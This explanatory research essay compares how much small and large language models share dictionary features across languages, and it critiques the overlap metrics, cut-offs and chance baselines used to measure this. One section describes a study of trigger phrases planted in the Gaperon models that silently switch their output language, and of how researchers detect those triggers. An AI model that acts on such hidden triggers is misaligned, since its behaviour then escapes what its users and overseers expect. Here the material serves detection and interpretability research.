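# Do Larger Language Models Share More Features Across Languages? Comparing Model Sizes with Separately Trained Dictionaries

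## Features, dictionaries and sharing across languages

Cross-lingual feature sharing is a language model's use of the same internal components, called features, for text in different languages. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and most large ones handle dozens of languages. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, find features with a tool called a dictionary. It breaks a model's internal state into parts that people can often recognise, such as one for antonyms or one for French quotation marks. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. Greater size may be the cause, but the two models may also differ in other ways, and so may their dictionaries.

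### Tokens, layers and neurons

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Developers fix the tokenizer before they train the model, and different families of models use different ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer with a special "Caps Lock" token, which turns the acronym "DAG" into that token followed by lower-case "dag". Common English words usually take one token, while words in other languages more often take several. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the French word "contraire" (opposite) takes more than one token in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the model has to join the pieces before it can treat them as a word.

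The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Most layers have an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position. The MLP block does this with many small units called neurons, each of which computes one number from the list it receives.

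Looking at which texts activate each neuron is often a poor way to study a model, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A polysemantic neuron could mislead a study of sharing across languages, because its activity on both Korean and English would look like sharing even though the texts that activate it may have nothing in common.

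In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a neuron's highest activations are about as interpretable as those of a unit in a learned dictionary. The neuron's mix of unrelated meanings appears when one samples from its whole range of activations. Most work on sharing across languages has nevertheless moved from neurons to dictionaries.

### Training a dictionary

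A dictionary is a learned set of features that rewrites one model's activations as a sum of a few active features. A feature is a direction or unit, found by the dictionary, that is active on some inputs and often matches a recognisable concept. (Some papers call it a "latent", to keep the thing the dictionary found apart from the concept it may stand for.)

The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations at one layer. They run a large amount of text through the finished model, leave the model itself unchanged, and collect its activations. Write $x$ for the list of $n$ activations at one token. The SAE computes

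$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder, which turns the $n$ activations into $M$ numbers, one for each feature, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a version in which each feature has its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold stay unchanged and those below it become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an encoder output of 2.1 stays at 2.1 and one of 0.4 becomes 0. Another common version, the TopK SAE, keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero.

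The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, which should be close to the original $x$.

Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

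The first term is the square of the reconstruction error, which is the part of the model's activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each feature that is active on the token. The dictionary's L0 is the average number of active features per token, and its width is the total number of features, $M$.

Reducing one term tends to increase the other. With no penalty on active features, a wide dictionary can copy the activations almost exactly, but nothing in training favours features that are meaningful on their own. With a heavy penalty, only a handful of features are active at any token and much of $x$ is lost. Researchers choose different points between these extremes. For selected layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to about a million features and target L0s of 10, 50 and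 150, using a variant of the penalty that steers the number of active features towards a target. In their tests on the 1B-parameter model, both a higher L0 and a greater width lowered the error. Because the set of active features varies between dictionaries trained on the same model, the number of features active on a French sentence depends on which dictionary is used.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that this kind of objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity but does not test whether the dictionary has recovered the structure actually present in the model. It treats the label that a researcher gives a feature ("largeness", "French") as a hypothesis to test on new examples. It also warns against reading an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent, since a more specialised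 feature may be carrying it. The threshold can also make information seem absent. If the encoder gives a feature 0.6 on an English word and 0.4 on its Chinese translation, a threshold of 0.5 counts the feature as active in English and inactive in Chinese, although the encoder's response to the two words was nearly the same.

Anthropic's comparison of model sizes used a different kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An SAE reconstructs its own input activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from that block's input. In a CLT, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

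Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported on the order of a hundred active features per token. Those widths are totals across all layers, while SAE widths usually refer to a single layer, so the two are not directly comparable.

### One feature, three languages

A model might have a separate feature for each of the words "large", "grand" and "大". Or it might have one feature for largeness that is active on all three words, and other features that represent which language is in use. In the second case, the largeness feature is shared across the three languages.

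Lindsey and colleagues found something close to the second arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, and it completed each version with the opposite of "small". Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for saying "large", while a separate group of features represented the language. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

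However, a feature can be active without much influence on the answer. When the researchers kept only the most influential features, just 10 of the 27 remained for every prompt. Their interventions give better evidence that the shared features affect the model's output. They suppressed the antonym features and put in synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model then produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal activation, so the intervention does not closely reflect the model's normal operation. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the model used separate mechanisms to answer in French and Chinese.

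The same model also has features specific to one language. One kind is active at an opening quotation mark in French text and helps to make the next word French. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for such features systematically in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used parallel text, the same passages in different languages, taking ten languages from Flores-200, a collection of English sentences with translations into 200 languages. Because the meaning stays fixed, a feature that is much more active on the French version than on the others is probably responding to the French. When they removed the top two French features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, its predictions of French text worsened most and its predictions of Japanese hardly changed. Its predictions of Spanish also worsened when the features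 were removed at some layers. In six of those layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. So a "French feature" can be partly Spanish, and whether it counts as shared or language-specific depends on the researcher's threshold.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used a very strict definition of a language-specific feature. The feature had to be active in at least 98% of the example texts in its language, and less than half as often in every other language. They tested fifteen languages on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and found 540 such features out of about two million. A feature for one French verb would fail the first test even if it responded only to French. The 540 are therefore markers of a language as a whole, and their small number does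 not show that nearly all the other features are shared. The language-specific features lay mostly in the middle and late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle ones.

A shared feature may not represent a shared concept. *LangFIR* (2026) shows two features of Llama 3.1 8B that are active regardless of language. One is active almost everywhere, with an activation density of 88%, and the other responds to headings and punctuation. Both would count as shared between a French paragraph and its English translation, but also between two paragraphs on unrelated subjects.

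### The question

Lindsey and colleagues measured sharing by dividing the number of features active on both a text and its translation by the number active on either. The question here is whether that proportion differs between two models that have the same training recipe, data and tokenizer and differ only in their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

The effect of size alone includes the effect of having more or wider layers, since these are what make a model larger. A confounder is something else that changes with model size and could itself produce the measured trend. For example, if the larger model also saw more Chinese text in training, it might share more features between English and Chinese for that reason, and a small model trained on the same data might do the same.

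The dictionary can also confound comparisons between model sizes, even when researchers hold its settings fixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many features in a transcoder are near-copies of a single MLP neuron. In the Gemma 3 family, the fraction rose steadily with model size, from 3.6% of the dictionary for the 1B model to 17.7% for the 27B model. They explain that larger models have more neurons but the transcoders all had the same width, so there were more neurons to copy for each place in the dictionary. Their result does not concern languages, but the proportion of features shared across languages is also a proportion of what a dictionary contains, so it could change with model size in the same indirect way.

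Whether two models have the same features is a related question, easily confused with whether one model shares features across languages. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, study it as the universality hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on similar representations of concepts. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) defines a universal feature as one that corresponds to the same concept regardless of the model's size or architecture.

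How well features match between two models is a separate question from how much each model shares features across languages. Suppose a small and a large model both have three separate features for "large", "grand" and "大". Their features match perfectly, but neither model shares anything across languages. If the large model instead has a single feature for all three words, it shares more across languages than the small model does, but the two models' features match less well.

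The same overlap calculation can compare features across languages within one model or across different models, so the two measurements are easy to confuse. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports overlap scores between 0.591 and 0.614 for the features active in two different models on matching inputs. Such a comparison requires a way to identify the same feature in both models, but researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models with different tokenizers. They first had to align stretches of text that the tokenizers had split in different places.

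Measuring how much one model shares features across languages doesn't require matching features between models, because its English and French features come from the same dictionary. The difficulty returns when comparing the small model's score with the large model's, because the two scores depend on different dictionaries.

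## The claim that larger models share more, and the models behind it

Anthropic's claim about model size rests on one short experiment, which Lindsey and colleagues ran alongside their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small". They had seen the same pattern when Haiku completed sentences about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold in English, French and Chinese. Each time, a small group of features active in all three languages did the central step. These features made up at most 2.6% of the nodes in the researchers' diagrams of the computation, but between 10% and 58% of the paths through the diagrams passed through them. Because a few hand-picked prompts can't show how common such features are, the researchers turned to whole paragraphs.

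### Translated paragraphs

The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate each one into French and Chinese.
2. They ran every version through the model and recorded which features were active anywhere in it.
3. They calculated the overlap (features active on both versions divided by features active on either) separately for each paragraph, pair of languages and layer.
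4. They repeated the calculation with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, to get a baseline.
5. They did all of this for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a smaller model.

Suppose that in one layer, 40 features are active on the English paragraph, 50 on the Chinese one, and 18 of these on both. Then 72 features are active on at least one version, and the overlap score is 18/72, or 0.25. A feature counts if it is active on even one token, so longer texts tend to score higher.

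The baseline is needed because some features, such as those for punctuation, are active on almost any text. If translations score 0.25 and unrelated paragraphs score 0.08, the difference must come from something the translations share. This is usually their meaning, but translations also share numbers, many names and a similar layout.

Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues connect this to the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words, while late layers turn the result back into tokens of a particular language. The axis of the published graph goes up only to about 0.3, so even in the middle layers, well over half of the features active on a paragraph or its translation were active on just one of the two.

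The pattern across layers depends partly on the kind of dictionary. A cross-layer transcoder feature counts only towards the layer it reads from. Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in layer 1. If all these features were also active in French, the separate transcoders would show sharing in several layers and the cross-layer transcoder in only one.

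Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model. The gap was larger for the two pairs that include Chinese than for English and French.

The two pairs that include Chinese are the more demanding test. English and French share an alphabet and many words, so a feature for the spelling "important" can be active on both versions of a text without representing anything more general. English and Chinese have few such overlaps. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the Chinese pairs as both lacking a common alphabet and linguistically distant, and three languages are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

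### "More than twice the proportion"

In their closing discussion, Lindsey and colleagues compare Haiku with "a smaller, less capable model" and suggest that shared representations are "linked to model capabilities". This wording is careful because a model can become more capable through more data or better training without gaining parameters. Elsewhere they are less careful and write that multilingual features make up an increasing fraction of a model's representations "with scale".

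Anthropic wrote that "the shared circuitry increases with model scale" in the summary for general readers that contains the "more than twice" figure. This claim has three problems.

One is that two models make a difference, not a trend. Anything that distinguishes these two particular models could be responsible for it.

The word "circuitry" also goes beyond what the experiment measured. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they influence each other and the output, but the experiment counted only active features and ignored the connections. This omission can matter a great deal. In the prompts about the opposite of "small", only half of the features active in all three languages were also influential in all three. The share of paths in the eggplant, Peru and gold examples comes closer to measuring shared circuitry, but Lindsey and colleagues report it only for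 Haiku.

Finally, Anthropic does not specify what "more than twice" refers to. It could describe one language pair or an average of three, the middle layers or all of them, and scores with or without the baseline subtracted. These choices can change the ratio. For example, if Haiku scores 0.20, the smaller model scores 0.12, and the baseline is 0.06 for both, Haiku's score is 1.7 times the smaller model's before subtracting the baseline and 2.3 times after. Because the gap was smaller for English and French, the pairs with Chinese probably contribute most to the figure.

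### The two Anthropic models

Lindsey and colleagues refer only to "the smaller model" in their text, but they label it "18L" in the legend of their graph. In the companion paper on methods, Ameisen and colleagues use that name for an 18-layer research model. It went through only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Haiku, a production model that Anthropic offers to customers, also went through fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to behave as an assistant.

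Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary with 30 million features for Haiku throughout their paper. They do not specify which of the 18-layer model's dictionaries they used for the overlap experiment, but the largest had 10 million features. The table lists the differences that the two papers document.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Pretraining only | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
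| Widths of the dictionaries | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Text for training the dictionaries | Pretraining text | Pretraining and fine-tuning text |
| Sparsity penalty for wider dictionaries | Constant | Higher |
| Training tokens, largest dictionary | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| L0, largest dictionary | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error, largest dictionary | About 11.5% | 21.7% |

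The difference in fine-tuning could affect how much languages share features. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku had features for harmful requests in general, which drew on narrower features for particular kinds of harmful content. They think the narrower features came from pretraining and that fine-tuning joined them. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning also joins French features to Chinese ones, but the overlap experiment cannot rule it out.

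The sparsity settings also differed. Ameisen and colleagues raised the penalty for Haiku's wider dictionaries because L0 would otherwise have grown with width. They generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, which gave results they could interpret in their diagrams. That was sensible for their purpose, but it doesn't make the two models comparable. Haiku's largest dictionary has more than two and a half times as many active features per token as the smaller model's. With more features active on every paragraph, more may appear in both versions by chance. Subtracting the baseline should correct for some of this.

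The difference in width may have the opposite effect, making the measured gap smaller than the real one. When a dictionary gets wider, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, and a feature for largeness could split into one for English and one for Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues note that this splitting makes their measure of generalisation a lower bound. Haiku's dictionary is the wider of the two, so splitting might have hidden more sharing in Haiku than in the smaller model.

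That argument depends on 30 million features being a lot for Haiku. Haiku's dictionary leaves out nearly twice the proportion of its model's activity that the 18-layer model's dictionary does, even though it has three times as many features and was trained on five times as much text. So it may be coarser relative to what it has to describe. A coarse dictionary has room for fewer specialised features, and the broad ones it learns may be more likely to cover several languages. The published figures aren't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

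Much else about the two models is unknown. Anthropic has not disclosed:

- how many parameters either model has;
- how much text each model saw in pretraining, or what share of it was French or Chinese;
- the mix of languages in the text for training the dictionaries;
- whether the two models have the same tokenizer.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the 18-layer model's tokenizer, the one with the "Caps Lock" token, but do not mention whether Haiku's is the same. It may well be, and the two models may also have been trained on similar proportions of Chinese. The lack of public information on either point is not evidence that the models differ.

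### Trigger phrases in a 1B and an 8B model

A more recent comparison, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), uses models that are far better documented publicly. It studied the 1B and 8B models of Gaperon, a family of English-French models. The developers had planted two trigger phrases in them. When an English prompt ends with one phrase, the model continues in French, and the other phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers asked whether the same features detect both phrases.

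They trained a separate SAE on the activations after almost every layer of each model. To find the features that detect a phrase, they compared prompts ending in that phrase with ordinary translation requests and with random text from the pretraining data. They then gave each feature an F1 score, which combines two proportions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $R$ (recall) is the proportion of prompts containing the phrase that activate the feature at the phrase's last token. $P$ (precision) is the proportion of the feature's activations that come from these prompts rather than from the comparison texts. F1 is high only when both are high. One feature in the 8B model was active on 99.4% of the prompts with the French trigger, but only 21.3% of its activations came from them, so its F1 was 0.35.

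Antoun and colleagues counted a feature as shared if it scored at least 0.8 for both phrases. In the 1B model they found no shared features in any of 10 eligible layers. In the 8B model they found some in 13 of 27 eligible layers, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.370. (They do not define "eligible", but it presumably means that at least one feature in the layer passed the cut-off.)

So large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If a layer in the 1B model were as likely to have a shared feature as a layer in the 8B model, ten layers in a row without one would occur about once in 700 tries. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the ten layers as independent tests, when neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

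The mean of 0.370 is harder to interpret because the paper does not specify which layers it covers. If it covers all 27 layers, the 13 with shared features have a high average overlap of 0.77. If it covers only those 13, the average over all 27 is about 0.18.

The features that the 8B model shares need not represent any concept that French and German text have in common. In both conditions the prompt is in English and ends with a planted phrase, so a shared feature is one that detects either phrase. Antoun and colleagues describe it as a reusable component for detecting triggers. Their result is consistent with larger models reusing more of their features, but they did not measure what Lindsey and colleagues measured with translated paragraphs.

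### How a cut-off can exaggerate a difference

A cut-off of 0.8 could make a small difference in detection look like a complete absence of sharing. For example, a feature in the small model might score 0.83 for the French trigger and 0.78 for the German one, while a similar feature in the large model scores 0.86 and 0.81. The two features behave almost identically, but only the large model's would count as shared. If the small model's features are slightly worse detectors in general, this could happen in layer after layer. Detection did differ between the Gaperon models. It weakened in the later layers of the 1B model but stayed strong over a wider range of layers in the 8B model.

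A cut-off can also raise the overlap by excluding features that respond to only one phrase. In one of the 8B model's layer-15 dictionaries, for example, one feature scored 0.999 for both triggers, and another scored 0.655 for the French trigger only. A cut-off of 0.8 keeps only the shared feature, so the overlap is 1, while a cut-off of 0.5 keeps both features and lowers the overlap to 0.5.

One feature can change the result this much because so few features are involved. Even with a loose cut-off of 0.05, Antoun and colleagues found only about three candidates per layer for the French trigger in either model. A layer's overlap score can then take only a few values, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. Results at several cut-offs would show whether the contrast between the models depends on the 0.8 cut-off.

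The choice of dictionary has an even larger effect. For layer 15 of the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries of two widths, with two targets for L0, at three places in the layer: the attention block, the MLP block and the activations after the whole layer. The table, calculated from their list of each dictionary's best detectors, shows how many of the features that passed a cut-off of 0.8 for either trigger passed it for both.

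| Width | Target L0 | After the whole layer | Attention block | MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| 131,072 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Every cell uses the same model and layer, yet the overlap ranges from none to complete. Most of the variation comes from where in the layer the researchers looked, which they held fixed when they compared the two model sizes. But in the attention block, raising the wider dictionary's target L0 from 1 to 5 was enough to raise the overlap from 0 to 1. Without labels, someone might well conclude that those two results came from different models.

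### Differences between the Gaperon models

In the comparison of sizes, every dictionary had a target L0 of 1. The dictionaries for the 1B model had about 65,000 features and those for the 8B model about 131,000. This is a reasonable match because the 8B model's list of activations is also twice as long, so each dictionary has 32 features for every number in the list. Both models could instead have been given the same number of features, but the larger model's dictionary would then be relatively coarser. The low L0 also complicates the comparison. If only about one feature is active on each token, that feature has to stand for nearly everything the model represents there. Whether the dictionary uses one feature for both triggers or one for each may therefore depend on how it divides up its features, as well as on the model.

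*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of both models. Both use the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, so a difference in tokenizer cannot explain the result. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters by the paper's count, has 16 layers and the larger has 32, a difference that is part of what makes it larger.

The two models' training data also differed. The smaller model was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the larger one on 4 trillion. If the trigger phrases made up the same share of the text in both cases, the larger model was trained on them a third more often. The developers also changed the mix of data during training, usually when a model stopped improving, so the two models followed different schedules. For example, the smaller model was trained on about 100 billion tokens of a mix with more high-quality and synthetic text, and the larger one on about 500 billion.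 English made up 54–65% of the tokens across these mixes and French 24–39%. German made up less than 1%, according to Antoun and colleagues, so both models are weak in German.

Godey and colleagues report that the smaller model improved little in the second half of its training and may have reached the limit of its capacity, while the 8B model was still improving at the end. This difference could be an effect of size, and greater sharing could be part of that effect. Measuring how much of the difference is due to the data would require a 1.5B model trained on the same 4 trillion tokens in the same order.

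A third model size would also have helped. Antoun and colleagues tried to train dictionaries on Gaperon's 24B model, but the training did not converge reliably.

### Explanations that remain open

The two comparisons are consistent with a real effect of size. They are also consistent with several other explanations, some of which apply to only one of them:

- The larger model learned from more text, or from a different mix. This is true of the Gaperon models and unknown for Anthropic's.
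- Haiku saw proportionally more French or Chinese than the 18-layer model, or has a tokenizer that treats those languages differently.
- Fine-tuning, which Haiku had and the 18-layer model did not, produced some of the shared features.
- The larger model is more capable for reasons other than its size, and a small model with better training would share just as much.
- The larger model's dictionary is coarser relative to the model, so its features are broader and more of them cover both languages or both triggers.
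- Haiku's dictionary has more active features per token, which raises the overlap between any two texts.
- Another training run of the same dictionary would have given a different score. Neither comparison reports how much the overlap varies between runs.
- The cut-off of 0.8 turned a modest difference between the Gaperon models into an absolute one.

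## How the overlap score is computed and what shifts it

Several of these explanations work through the overlap score itself, which can rise or fall without any change in how a model handles languages. For one layer, let $A$ be the set of features active on an English text and $B$ the set active on its Chinese translation. The overlap score is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}$$

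The score is 0 if the texts have no active features in common and 1 if they activate exactly the same ones.

If the two sets differ in size, the score cannot reach 1. For example, if the English text activates 400 features and the Chinese text activates 600, they can share at most 400, so the score cannot exceed 400/600, or about 0.67.

The score also rises faster than the number of shared features, because each additional shared feature makes the denominator smaller. If two texts each activate 100 features, a score of 0.15 means they share 26, and a score of 0.30 means they share 46. The score doubles while the number of shared features grows by only about three quarters.

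### Deciding which features count as active

Lindsey and colleagues counted a feature if it was active anywhere in a paragraph. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, counted only the features active at a text's last token. Karne ran 300 professionally translated sentences through Gemma 3 27B with dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. The overlap between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it averaged 0.39 across layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

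With the last-token method, a long text has no more chances to activate a feature than a short one. The drawback is that everything depends on one position, which in a written sentence is usually a full stop. Karne also tried combining all the tokens. Averaging them gave erratic results from layer to layer, and taking the maximum pushed the scores close to 1, so that translations no longer stood out clearly from unrelated sentences. (The maximum was probably taken over the model's activations before the encoder, which is different from counting features active anywhere. The English sentences averaged 26 tokens, with about 22 active features at a token, so each would activate fewer than 600 of the 16,384 features. Two unrelated sentences are unlikely to activate nearly the same 600.)

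The features active on a single word depend heavily on the words around it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives in front of a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and recorded which features were active on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features became inactive. If one compatible adjective can change the active features this much within English, a low overlap score between English and Chinese need not mean that the model treats the two languages very differently.

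Bolik and colleagues also tested whether overlap reflects how people judge similarity of meaning. They ranked the members of categories such as birds by how much their features overlapped with those of the category's name. In Gemma 3 270M, these rankings barely correlated with people's judgements of which members are most typical.

Researchers must also decide how strong an activation must be to count. The simplest rule accepts anything above zero, and how strict that is depends on the dictionary. In the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, any activation above zero has already passed the feature's own threshold. In one middle layer, Karne found that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. Most active features in that layer would therefore still count under a slightly stricter rule.

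Other dictionaries let through many weak activations. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a jump in their measure of sharing in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B to features with small activations, which strongly affected the measure despite having little effect on the reconstruction.

A higher cut-off would remove such features, but no single value suits them all. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports that features' maximum activations vary widely, so one feature might never reach a fixed cut-off that another nearly always exceeds. The paper therefore counts a feature as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum over 17.5 million tokens. A relative cut-off is useful for comparing models, whose activations can differ in scale. But like a fixed cut-off, it can miss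 a feature that responds more weakly in Chinese than in English.

Another option is to drop the cut-off and weight features by their activations. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ on one text and $b_i$ on the other, the weighted score is

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Suppose one feature has activations of 10 in English and 8 in Chinese, while ten others have an activation of 0.2 in only one language. The unweighted score is 1/11, or 0.09, and the weighted score is 8/12, or 0.67. The unweighted score is the share of active features that the texts have in common, while the weighted score is closer to the share of total activity. Features with naturally large activations can dominate the weighted score. The thresholds in Karne's middle layer ranged from about 200 to 5,200, so it would make sense to divide each feature's activation by its own maximum before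 computing the score.

All of these versions give one score per layer, so a whole model's score has to be a summary, such as the average or the peak. Karne's 0.39 is an average over layers, and the highest layer reached 0.57. Comparing one model's average with another's peak would be meaningless. Models of different sizes also usually have different numbers of layers, so Karne plotted layers by relative depth, which lines up the middle of one model with the middle of another.

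### Scoring one feature at a time

Entropy scores take a different approach and rate each feature by how evenly its activity is spread across languages. Harrasse and colleagues used one to study small models that they had trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For a feature $f$, let $A_l(f)$ be the number of text sequences in language $l$ on which it is active. The share of its activity in that language, and its entropy score, are

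$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one active only in French scores 0, and one with its activity split equally between French and German scores 0.43.

This calculation needs comparable amounts of text in each language but no translations, so it does not measure whether a feature responds to the same meaning in each. A feature active on French recipes and equally often on Chinese legal documents would get the same entropy score as a feature for recipes in both languages. The overlap score separates the two cases, because only the second feature would be active on both a French recipe and its Chinese translation.

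The entropy score also does not depend on how often a feature is active. A feature for commas and a feature for eggplants can both score 1, although the first is active on almost every text. In a plain average, every feature counts equally, so the many rare features largely determine the result. Harrasse and colleagues multiplied each score by the feature's activation rate, which gives frequent features most of the influence.

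Their results also depended on which texts they used. Scores were consistently lower on the 100 sequences that activated each feature most strongly than on a large general sample. Entropy scores from two models are comparable only if they were computed with the same weighting and the same kind of sample.

Some studies combine the two approaches. Andrylie and colleagues first used an entropy-based score to pick out 503 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B as shared between languages, then calculated the overlap between pairs of languages within that selection. The result indicates which languages tend to share features, but not how much of the model's activity is shared, because the selection removed nearly all the features.

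Harrasse and colleagues also report an overlap that divides the number of shared features by the number in one language instead of the number in either. The result depends on which language is chosen. If all 100 French features are also among 1,000 English ones, the overlap is 100% when divided by the French count and 10% when divided by the English count. For language-specific features, they found overlaps of roughly 77% to 89%, which are hard to reconcile with their definition. They call a feature specific to a language if that language accounts for at least half of the sequences on which the feature is active. A feature could meet this condition for two languages only if each accounted for exactly half, so the figures are probably based on some other definition.

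### How much overlap to expect by chance

It is possible to work out how many features unrelated texts should share. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active on a randomly chosen English paragraph, and $q_i$ the probability that it is active on a randomly chosen Chinese one. If the paragraphs are unrelated, the feature is active on both with probability $p_i q_i$. Adding these probabilities over the whole dictionary gives the expected number of shared features:

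$$E\big[|A \cap B|\big] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

This is true even if some features tend to be active together, since expected values can always be added. The expected number of features active on at least one of the paragraphs is the sum of $p_i + q_i - p_i q_i$, so the chance level of the overlap score is approximately

$$J_0 \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i (p_i + q_i - p_i q_i)}$$

(It is approximate because the average of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the averages. The error is small when each text activates hundreds of features.)

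Ecologists use the same score to compare where species live. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* that the expected score is exactly $pq/(p+q-pq)$ if two species occur independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$ that are the same at every site. When comparing languages, texts take the place of species and features take the place of sites.

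Features are far from equally likely to be active. In one layer, Karne counted an average of 22.4 active features out of 16,384. If all features were equally likely to be active, $p$ and $q$ would both be 0.0014 and the chance level would be 0.0007. Karne measured a baseline of 0.13, averaged over all layers, which is nearly 200 times higher.

Most of this gap must come from features that are frequent in both languages. For a dictionary of $M$ features with average probabilities $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$,

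$$\sum_i p_i q_i = M\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + M\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$$

The first term is the expected number of shared features if all features were equally frequent. The covariance in the second term is large when features that are common in English are also common in Chinese.

A few common features can greatly raise the overlap expected by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 rare features, each active on 1% of paragraphs in either language, and 20 common ones, each active on 90%. An average paragraph activates 100 rare features and 18 common ones. Two unrelated paragraphs share an average of one rare feature and 16.2 common ones, so the common features account for 94% of the chance overlap. The chance score is 17.2 shared features divided by the 218.8 active in at least one of the paragraphs, or 0.08. Without the common features, it would be 0.005.

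Another model's dictionary might have 40 common features and 8,200 rare ones. An average paragraph would still activate 118 features, but the chance level would be 0.16, twice as high. Two dictionaries can therefore have different chance levels even if their average number of active features is the same. Dictionary width can also affect the chance level, for instance when feature splitting replaces one common feature with several rarer ones.

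Frequent features can also lower the score if they are active in only one language. Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in each language that were active on 50% to 100% of its tokens, and most of the frequent features in their dictionaries were language-specific. A feature that is active on all French text and no English text adds one to the denominator of every English–French comparison and nothing to the numerator, so it lowers the score for both translations and unrelated texts.

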